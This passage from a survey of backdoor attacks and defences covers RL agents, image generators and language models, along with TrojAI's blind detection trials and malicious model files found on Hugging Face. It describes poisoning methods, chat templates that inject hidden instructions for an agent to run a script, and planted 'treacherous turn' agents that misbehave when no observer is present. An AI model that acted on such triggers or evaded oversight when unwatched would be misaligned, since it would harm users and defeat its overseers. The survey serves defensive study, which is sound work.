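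*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) first identifies the trigger and then retrains the policy to withstand it. It looks for the trigger with explanation techniques, which identify the parts of an observation that most influence an agent's behaviour. Yuan and colleagues also argue theoretically that the retraining improves a backdoored agent's performance when triggers are present. The defender needs the agent's weights and, because SHINE is meant for poisoned environments, access to episodes in which the trigger appears.

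Other researchers disagree about how well SHINE works. Yu and colleagues report that it restored the triggered Breakout agent's score to 570.9, far above the original 445.3. The surplus probably comes from the extra training, so the score overstates how much removing the backdoor helped. Chen and colleagues, who designed Plan2Cleanse, could not reproduce SHINE's published results. They used the official code for Atari games, tried other settings and exchanged several emails with SHINE's first author, but eventually left the method out of their comparison.

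The defences for diffusion models also find the trigger before they remove the backdoor. Elijah retrains the network to treat noise shifted by the recovered trigger like ordinary noise, which breaks the trigger's link to the target picture even if the defender doesn't know what that picture is. Diff-Cleanse removes parts of the network that respond to the recovered trigger. Both methods are more targeted than fine-pruning, but only if they recover the right trigger.

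### Monitoring an agent's actions

A user who cannot retrain a policy can still watch what it does. BehaviorGuard compares the probability that the policy gives each action with its normal average μ and standard deviation σ:

drift = ½ × sum over the actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.5 and 0.5, each is three standard deviations from its average, and the drift is ½ × (3² + 3²) = 9. The method does not search for a trigger, so the trigger's form should matter less.

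After the drift has exceeded the 95th percentile of its normal range for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard has a 50% chance of replacing the policy's chosen action with a reference action at each further step above that threshold. The check on whole runs also uses a 95th percentile as its threshold, so it should flag about one clean run in 20.

Yu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored, where 1 means a full return to normal:

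mitigation rate = (defended − triggered) / (clean − triggered)

In Breakout, BehaviorGuard raised the triggered score from 33.1 to 517.8, so its rate was 484.7 / 412.2, or 1.18. The table shows the averages for different kinds of attack.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, BACKDOORL and MARNet | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Attack with bounded rewards, like Q-Incept | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
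| Patch that moves around the screen over four steps | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequence of actions within a team of agents | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

BIRD and SHINE do worse when the attack keeps its rewards within bounds or spreads the trigger over several steps, which fits their reliance on abnormal rewards and recognisable patterns. Yu and colleagues' claim that SHINE struggles with the sequences of moves in competitive games is too strong. In their own results, SHINE restored the winning rate to 47.2%, 35.8% and 45.2% in three such games, compared with 48.7%, 33.0% and 49.9% for the same agents without a trigger.

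BehaviorGuard's replacement actions work surprisingly well, given that they are chosen regardless of the current game state. Each replacement is the most common action at that time step in clean games. In Breakout, the most common action at step 300 has little to do with where the ball is now. Interrupting a long run of harmful actions may be enough for the policy to recover by itself. If so, the defence might do badly in tasks where one wrong action causes a crash. It would also react too late to a trigger that does its damage in fewer than five steps.

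The defender must also know what normal behaviour looks like. Running the suspect policy without a trigger provides a baseline for detecting changes during use. But Yu and colleagues claim that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present, and checking for that requires statistics from an honest policy for the same task. A defender who has downloaded the only policy available might not have those statistics. In competitive games, a backdoor made the drift scores unusually uniform instead of more spread out, so the detector needed an additional measure of how quickly the scores' distribution changes. Adding this measure raised ROC-AUC, a detection score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.80–0.84 to 0.96–0.98. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who train a policy to avoid drift.

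*PolicyGuard* (2026) also judges each step separately. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as inputs get further from its training examples, and treats high uncertainty as a warning sign. In plots of the agent's internal features, triggered steps form separate clusters from normal ones. Like BehaviorGuard, *PolicyGuard* needs a good sample of normal behaviour. In its tests, a training set of about 20,000 examples gave the best balance between detection and resource use.

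When an opponent's move is close to a trigger found in the earlier search, Plan2Cleanse simulates many possible responses and replaces the agent's action with the one that has the highest expected return. This raised a humanoid's winning rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0% of games, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which could help such an agent too. With four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse did better, at 40.3% compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

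Each corrected action in the robot games required about 2,000 simulated steps, which a real robot may not have time for. The mobile-network controller needed only about 50 steps and took 26 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation. The defence also does not react to a trigger that the search has missed.

### Monitoring an image generator's inputs and outputs

For generators that start from noise, the simplest check is to compare the starting noise with the distribution it should have, as DisDet (2024) does. The average of 3,072 ordinary noise values, enough for a small colour picture, has a standard deviation of about 0.018. If a trigger raises 588 of these values by 0.5, the average rises by 0.096, or more than five standard deviations. The check takes little computation and does not use the model. DisDet reports that it caught every trigger tried from earlier attacks.

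DisDet requires the defender to see the starting noise. A defender who controls the noise could instead draw fresh noise, which would remove the trigger without any test. DisDet is therefore more useful when the noise comes from somewhere else, such as a user or a separate program.

UFID (2024) uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It resembles STRIP, a 2019 defence that blends a suspicious picture with other pictures and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. The answer for a normal picture should change, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. A generator doesn't output labels, so UFID makes several altered copies of the input, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. Adding random phrases to "a boat on a lake" should produce varied pictures, but if the prompt also contains a trigger for one fixed image, the pictures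 should look much the same.

This method works without access to the model's weights, so a company could apply it to a model that it rents. But each request now requires several pictures instead of one, which multiplies the computation. The method also assumes that a backdoor makes the pictures unusually similar, which is truer of some targets than others. A backdoor that produces a different cat each time, or changes only the style, may give pictures that vary almost as much as normal ones. A harmless prompt for a famous painting may also cause a false alarm, because its pictures may all be very similar.

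Two defences from 2026 examine the intermediate steps of image generation. *Backdoor Sentinel* checks whether the noise predictions at successive steps are consistent, and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* models how denoising normally proceeds. A trigger that changes the picture being generated may disturb this process even if the prompt looks harmless and the result looks realistic. Both methods require access to the intermediate steps, and the second needs normal examples varied enough that an unusual but innocent prompt is not mistaken for an attack.

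### Conflicting results and narrow tests

Independent tests of the same defence can give very different results. With no trigger present, the projection defence by Bharti and colleagues kept 94% of a Breakout agent's normal score in the Plan2Cleanse experiments, but only 48% in the BehaviorGuard experiments. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to the projection itself, which alters every observation, whereas Chen and colleagues found that the defence did slightly better than their own method when the trigger appeared. The results depend strongly on the defence's settings, such as the size of the safe subspace, and researchers promoting a rival method have little reason to spend time improving them.

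Neural Cleanse did badly in both studies. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reduced a triggered Breakout agent's score from 16.25 to 6.45, which was worse than using no defence. But STRIP, another classifier defence, restored the Breakout agent in Yu and colleagues' tests to 444.6, almost exactly its normal score, and the Pong agent to 15.6, compared with a normal score of 16.9. Defences built for classifiers therefore do not always fail on policies, and the mixed results of TrojDRL's own defence tests support this.

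A more basic limitation of nearly all these tests is that the designers of each defence knew the attacks it would face. PolicyCleanse waits 50 steps because its designers had seen how long a BACKDOORL agent takes to fail, and Elijah looks for the size of shift that BadDiffusion produces. Many tests also use a handful of policies, or hundreds of generators that differ mainly in triggers and settings. Most triggers are patches or noise patterns that normal data do not contain, though the missing tile and the lava cross are exceptions.

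Later attacks have already defeated some of these methods, including Elijah, TERD and DisDet.

The table compares the versions of each idea and gives the assumption that is most likely to fail in practice.

| Idea | Classifier version | Policy version | Generator version | Unmet assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the trigger | Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch for each class | PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse look for an opponent's moves, and BIRD for a pattern in the observations | Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse look for a shift in the noise, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* for memorised text | The trigger has a form that the defender expects, and its effect is easy to recognise |
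| Inspect internal activity | Activation clustering splits the samples of each class | Vyas and colleagues look for neurons outside their normal range | T2IShield looks for attention maps that are too similar | Normal examples cover all innocent behaviour, and the trigger causes a large change |
| Prune or retrain | Fine-pruning deletes inactive neurons and retrains on clean data | PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE retrain after finding a trigger | Elijah retrains and Diff-Cleanse prunes after finding a shift | The defender has found the right trigger and can change the weights |
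| Monitor inputs and outputs | STRIP checks whether an answer survives changes to the input | BehaviorGuard and PolicyGuard look for unusual steps, and Plan2Cleanse replans when it recognises a trigger | DisDet checks the noise, UFID compares several pictures, and two defences from 2026 follow the denoising steps | The attack looks different from normal use, and the defender can react before the harm is done |

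## Blind detection trials across model types

In nearly all the defence tests described so far, the people who designed the defence also trained the backdoored models and knew which models had backdoors. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA launched in 2020, separated these jobs. IARPA paid several research teams to write detectors, while a separate group that included NIST trained the models and scored the results.

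### How the trials worked

Reese and colleagues describe a series of detection rounds, each covering one kind of model. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models, published some with labels, and kept the rest hidden. Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the hidden models using machines with no network connection. The team could not inspect these models or help the detector, which had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor. Over the whole programme, the organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

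These blind trials are stronger evidence than a designer's own test, because the teams could not choose backdoors that suited their methods. But the teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and might have used the scores to tune their detectors to the hidden models. To check for this, the organisers usually kept a second hidden set. In an image-classification round from February 2021, detectors often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, because the teams had overfitted to the published models. The detectors did not do significantly better on the first hidden set than on the second, so the teams had apparently not overfitted to the first.

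Although the trials were blind, teams in most rounds knew roughly what kind of backdoor to expect, because the published models came from the same production process as the hidden ones. The leaderboard's documentation page, NIST's *Results*, warns that a score applies only to the dataset in question and does not indicate a detector's general performance.

The main score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of having a backdoor than a randomly chosen clean one. The leaderboard also showed cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower cross-entropy is better. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor scores −ln 0.1, or 2.3, for that model, while one that answers 50% every time scores 0.69.

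### Reading a policy's responses to its inputs

Four rounds used the reinforcement-learning environments described earlier. The hidden test sets contained 238 agents for LavaWorld, 296 for Randomized LavaWorld, 48 for Colorful Memory and 80 for Safety Gymnasium.

One of the most successful methods, Universal Trojan Signatures, works without looking for a trigger. It assumes that a backdoor distorts an agent's judgement of good and bad states even when the trigger is absent. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid lava should become less inclined to move forward when there is lava ahead. This response can be measured as a derivative. If raising one input by 0.1 lowers the score for "forward" by 0.3, the derivative is −3. When Reese and colleagues compared a clean and a backdoored agent in the same position next to lava, only the clean agent had negative derivatives of this kind.

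The detector puts the suspect agent in a set of ordinary states and calculates how each action's score and the agent's estimate of the state's value change with each input. It also measures how evenly the agent spreads probability over the actions. A small neural network, trained on agents with known labels, then classifies the results. The defender needs the agent's weights to calculate the derivatives, but doesn't need observations that contain the trigger.

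The method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and, without further tuning, 0.98 in Randomized LavaWorld, where the trigger is a cross of lava squares instead of altered numbers. This suggests that the method does not depend on the form of the trigger. However, these results do not justify the name "universal", because both backdoors make the agent walk into lava. An agent trained to do something else when triggered might respond normally to lava.

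### Separating clean and backdoored weights with a line

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, did not run the suspect models at all. They treated each weight as a feature and trained a logistic regression on models with known labels:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the list of a model's weights, p is the probability of a backdoor, and the classifier learns w and b. Many networks have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, too many to fit from a few hundred examples. Huster and colleagues therefore tested which layers best separated backdoored models from clean ones, kept 25 blocks of weights, and chose the 1,000 most informative weights from them. A weight that is usually lower in backdoored models is as useful as one that is usually higher, so they ranked weights by how far their individual ROC-AUC was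 from 0.5. When all the models came from the same pretrained network, they first subtracted that network's weights, leaving only the changes made by later training.

Models trained from random starting weights are also hard to compare because two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the tenth weight in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. Sorting the weights in each block solves this but discards their positions. For example, the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.7). In a separate competition with MNIST classifiers, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

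The next table compares the unsorted version with the best rival on the TrojAI leaderboard.

| Round | Published models | Hidden models | Linear classification | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 185 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 238 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
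| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 222 | 296 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Huster and colleagues used the same method in every round, whereas most rivals adapted theirs each time. A good ranking does not guarantee usable probabilities. In Randomized LavaWorld, the method's cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than answering 50% for every agent, so some of its confident answers must have been badly wrong.

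It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights hardly differed between backdoored and clean models, even though a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. The effect of sorting is also puzzling, because the TrojAI agents also started from random weights, yet sorting made no difference in LavaWorld and lowered the score in Randomized LavaWorld from 0.89 to 0.87. The classifier may be picking up side effects of how the organisers trained their backdoored models, which a different attacker's models might not share.

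### Why small policies may be easier to check

Linear classification did better on image classifiers than on Randomized LavaWorld agents, so these scores do not show that policies are always easier to check than other models. But the agents had several features that make backdoors easier to detect, and large generators lack most of them.

The most obvious difference between the models is size. Dividing the size of each dataset by its number of models gives about 0.3 megabytes for a LavaWorld agent and 12.7 gigabytes for a language model in the April 2024 round, roughly 40,000 times as much. A large network has many weights that it does not need for its task, and a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread across them. When Reese and colleagues kept the dataset and trigger type fixed, a detector based on weight statistics became less accurate as models grew. They caution that the architectures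 also differed and that the detector needs more training examples for larger models. In one language round, Huster and colleagues found that backdoors in question-answering models were harder to detect in RoBERTa than in two less complex networks.

The supply of labelled examples also matters, because linear classification generally needs about 50 models with known labels. The organisers published more than 200 for each of the two lava environments, but only 12 language models in April 2024 and 11 in October. They released fewer in later rounds to encourage methods that need little calibration. Someone who downloads a single policy from a stranger may have no labelled examples, and would have to train dozens of clean and backdoored versions first. That is feasible for a small policy but very expensive for a large language model.

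Finally, the examples have to resemble the models under test. In the object-detection round of February 2023, the published and hidden models differed in their data and triggers, and linear classification fell to 0.52, close to chance. The only technique that scored above 0.8 used trigger inversion, which examines each suspect model directly. Linear classification can handle smaller differences. When Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on clothing classifiers with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with another, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

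### Language models, and no image generators

Backdoors can be detected even in large models. In the language-model round of April 2024, two teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00. This result is imprecise because there were only 12 hidden models. If six were clean and six backdoored, ranking one clean model as more suspicious than all the backdoored ones would have lowered the score to 0.83. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because a random ranking would separate the two groups perfectly only once in 924 attempts on average.

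The backdoors in this round were also easy to recognise. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that led to a fixed response, and the models had practically memorised both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given the word "mercury" would supply the other two words.

BAIT, one of the two successful methods, searches for the response instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a possible response and checks whether the model then predicts one continuation with unusually high probability. In its designers' tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged a score of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older search methods. The other method measures how strongly the beginning of a text determines its ending, which also reveals memorised sentences.

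The organisers then made the target behaviour less predictable. They trained models to follow a correct answer with an advertisement, as in the earlier frying-pan example, so a detector had no fixed sentence to reconstruct. The next detection round for language models, in October 2024, had 136 hidden models. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds, but not for this one, and conclude that large language models remain an unsolved problem.

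None of the 27 listed TrojAI datasets contains diffusion models or any other image generators. TrojAI's blind trials therefore have no results to compare with the near-perfect detection rates reported for Elijah, TERD and Diff-Cleanse on diffusion models.

### Moving to new domains and removing backdoors

Reese and colleagues found that a detection technique that works on one type of AI often fails on another. The general idea may carry over, but adapting it took the teams considerable work each time. Even within image classification, detectors written for one round often did badly on models from another, although one team's submissions became more general over successive rounds. False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models make mistakes that can look like a backdoor, and partly because some clean models contain natural triggers.

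They also conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure that it is gone. To score attempts at removal, the programme used a measure called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (attack success before − after) / before × (accuracy after / before)

If a repair cuts attack success from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

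In the June 2024 round on removing backdoors from image classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe had a fidelity of at least 0.94 and left an attack success rate of 7%. It adds a second network that corrects the suspect model's internal activity while the model runs. The team trained this network on backdoored classifiers from an earlier round, so the method also relied on examples that resembled the test.

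Removing backdoors from language models was much less successful. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the entry with the best fidelity scored 0.52, and the attack still worked 66% of the time. Part of that fidelity score could come from clean models that the method had left undamaged. Another entry reduced attack success to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, which is no better than guessing.

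### An attempt to produce hidden misbehaviour without poisoning

The organisers also tested whether an agent could learn to hide bad behaviour without anyone planting it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn": an AI system cooperates while people can still stop it, then pursues its own aims once they cannot. The organisers built simple environments in which a signal or a second agent represented a human observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would benefit from such a turn.

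No agent learned to make a treacherous turn through ordinary reinforcement learning, but the organisers easily produced the behaviour by poisoning the training data or training agents to imitate examples. The planted behaviour is in effect a backdoor triggered by the observer's absence. The failure of ordinary training is only weak evidence that treacherous turns are unlikely in general, because the environments were simple and an agent must find the rewarding sequence of actions by chance before it can learn it. Poisoning and imitation remove that obstacle by showing or rewarding the behaviour directly.

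## Evidence from models and data in use

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". Most of the public cases they knew of were academic demonstrations or simple attempts at poisoning. They had also run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. But TrojAI built no detectors for image generators, and its reinforcement-learning policies were small agents in simulated worlds, so this check provides little evidence about image generators, their add-on files or robot controllers.

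Later in 2026, security researchers reported several real attacks through model files. Those described below used malicious programs or hidden instructions, and none is a confirmed case of an attacker training a trigger into a model's weights.

### Malicious files, demonstrations and learned triggers

A downloaded model consists of weights and the code and settings needed to run them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with the code, which is ordinary malware, from poisoning, which changes the learned behaviour encoded in the weights. Malware scanners are the main defence against code tampering but are not designed to find a learned trigger.

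In November 2026, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face published what looked like a small Llama language model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), its files contained, instead of weights, a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program ran if a user loaded the model with a setting that allows custom code. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. The security company JFrog, which discovered the attack, found no real victims.

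Image generators are exposed to the same kind of attack. Researchers at Zafran Security found flaws in diffusers, a popular Hugging Face library, that let a specially prepared model repository run code on a user's computer despite a safeguard against this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Hugging Face released a fix in May 2026.

One real attack came closer to a backdoor. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. The five models were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a *chat template*, a short program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

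In the models from an account called timdedid, if the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The attacker had not trained the model to connect the trigger with the target behaviour. The model followed an instruction that the user could not see. Anyone who opens the template can read the trigger phrase, and replacing the template removes the attack without changing the weights.

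The other account, Mir2k, hid a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that loading software does not read. It later changed the templates so that the models would start every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program. This attack needed no trigger. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the five models but that a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama. The number of downloads is an upper limit on the number of people affected.

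A malicious template can be as selective as a learned backdoor. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports laboratory tests on 18 models in which a trigger phrase reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans.

People sometimes mistake researchers' demonstrations for attacks. In 2023, researchers uploaded PoisonGPT, a language model altered to spread false information, to Hugging Face under a name that users could confuse with a real publisher's. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* calls PoisonGPT a demonstration but also cites it as evidence that this kind of attack "has already happened in the wild". Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes another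 demonstration, in which the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear made an open model write code that attackers could exploit. She needed only ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, but her experiment isn't evidence that criminals have used such an attack.

People have also interfered with the training of real systems. Reese and colleagues mention spammers who tried to shift what Gmail's spam filter had learned, and a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. These cases show that outsiders and insiders can influence training, but they are not evidence of hidden triggers.

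### Triggers that nobody planted

Finding a working trigger in a published model would not prove that anyone had planted it. It could be a *natural trigger*, such as the grass that a model may use to recognise cows. If a model recognises schools in satellite pictures partly by their sports fields, an army could build a football pitch on a base so that the model labels the base a school.

Natural triggers seem to be common. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural counterparts to 20 types of planted backdoor. They found 315 in 56 normally trained models from the internet, an average of 5.6 per model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

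TrojAI's organisers approached the subject by examining false alarms. They took each team's best detector and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. The largest group was 36 of 252 clean text classifiers. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. The reviews may have created natural triggers, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on them, so false alarms alone do not show how many models have natural triggers.

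For image models, the organisers searched for natural triggers directly. They optimised patches to make clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign in a consistent way. The smallest patches placed on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, similar to the planted triggers. In backdoored models, the search sometimes found the planted trigger itself. When the organisers excluded these cases, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

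Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack from natural ones. This may be true of TrojAI's models, whose organisers designed the triggers to be reliable, but planted triggers are not always reliable. In a separate 2024 contest, planted triggers that were everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair, worked only 17.6% to 42.8% of the time. An investigator who found a weak trigger therefore could not tell from its success rate whether it was planted or natural.

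Ex-Ray, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, compares a trigger with the normal differences between two classes. Suppose Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, and a patch makes a face recogniser label photographs of Alex as Brian. If the patch changes mostly the same neurons as swapping their noses would, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural trigger. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. However, an attacker who expected the check could choose a trigger that resembles the target class.

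The organisers also proposed a statistical test for natural triggers, which compares a model's error rates on two groups of pictures of the same class:

z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures, and p\* is the error rate in both groups combined. In a test on satellite pictures of military facilities, comparing pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with those taken at other times gave a score of −14.3. This was the most extreme score from hundreds of time windows, but chance would hardly ever produce a score so far from zero.

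A large score does not necessarily mean an attacker would have a useful trigger, because the score also grows with the number of pictures. For error rates of 30% and 40%, z is −4.7 with 1,000 pictures in each group and −14.8 with 10,000. The test also assumes that attributes such as time and location are independent, which may not be true of satellite pictures.

There is less evidence about language models that generate text. TrojAI's study of natural triggers in these models measured only how much attention deliberately poisoned models gave to their planted triggers, so it does not show how common natural ones are. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge offers indirect evidence. Entrants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers the organisers had planted.

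Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding text that produced the harmful outputs was much easier than finding the planted triggers. The best competition entries had a recall, a measure of how well they recovered the planted triggers, of only about 0.16, and choosing random sentences similar to the example triggers did about as well. Some of the other texts that produced the harmful outputs may be unintended triggers created as a side effect of planting the backdoors. Microsoft found that incomplete or altered versions of a planted trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token is enough.

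A planted trigger may be harmless. Developers sometimes plant one as a fingerprint to identify their model. BackdoorAlign, a defence that Reese and colleagues describe, trains a model to answer safely whenever its operator adds a secret prompt. To blame an attacker for a trigger, an investigator would need further evidence, such as the poisoned data or records of who changed the model.

### Opportunities to poison public data

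Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website on the list closes, an attacker can buy its expired domain and put different pictures at the same addresses. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that this was practical. They calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of the captioned pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for $60.

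They also described an attack on datasets built from regular copies of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the next copy will be made can add malicious text just beforehand, and the text stays in the copy even if an editor soon removes it from the site. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture with the list would let developers reject pictures that had later changed, but not pictures that were already poisoned when the list was made.

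Later experiments suggest that an attacker could plant a backdoor with access to only a small amount of training data. In the pretraining experiments described earlier, about 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that a similar attack in a 2024 study survived later training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. These experiments don't show that anyone has poisoned a real developer's data with a trigger.

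Attackers might also gain access to finished models. The security company Wiz found weaknesses at the software company SAP and at Hugging Face that exposed customers' private AI files or models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes datasets, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An intruder with enough access could replace the weights of a popular model without persuading anyone to download a new one.

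Some people poison public data openly. Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers released in 2024, lets artists alter their pictures to discourage companies from using them without permission. The changes are hard for people to see but make a picture of a dog, for example, look more like a cat to an image generator in training. Because the caption is still "dog", the generator learns to draw the wrong animal.

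In experiments by Nightshade's designers, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, drew for one subject. So few are enough because even a huge dataset may contain relatively few pictures of a particular subject. The damage spread to related subjects. As in the garbage-truck experiments, anyone who asks for the subject can see the damage, so this is not a backdoor in the usual sense. The designers trained or fine-tuned the affected models themselves, so their results do not show that Nightshade has harmed any generator in public use. A company could avoid the altered pictures by filtering them out or using an older dataset.

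### What the absence of confirmed cases can show

How much we learn when a search finds no backdoor depends on how likely it was to find one if it existed. Suppose we think a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and our scanner never raises false alarms. If the scanner catches 90% of backdoors and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If it catches only 10%, the chance falls to about 9%.

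Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face with a tool that looks for malicious templates and hidden bytes, but not for triggers in the weights. The scanner described earlier looks for learned triggers by searching memorised text. Microsoft tested it on language models with up to 14 billion parameters and found few false alarms, but outsiders cannot use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

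Less reliable backdoors may be especially hard to detect. TrojAI's organisers took four detectors that had achieved perfect scores in a language-model round and tested them on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. In the worst case, a detector did no better than guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the detectors' ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can present the trigger many times might accept a lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to detect.

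A backdoor could also go unnoticed because the attacker has not used it yet, or because its effects look like ordinary mistakes. If a robot crashes after seeing a trigger, its operator may blame the camera or the training. Inspecting the training records might not help, because in the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack a practice opponent makes only legal moves and does not change the game's rewards.

The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against common, conspicuous backdoors, like the one triggered by "cool car", than against a backdoor that has a rare trigger and is meant for a single victim.

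Attackers may also have had little reason so far to train triggers into weights. A program hidden in a model file can steal passwords as soon as someone runs it, and a chat template can respond to a secret phrase without any training. If better scanning makes these methods less effective, learned backdoors may become more attractive.
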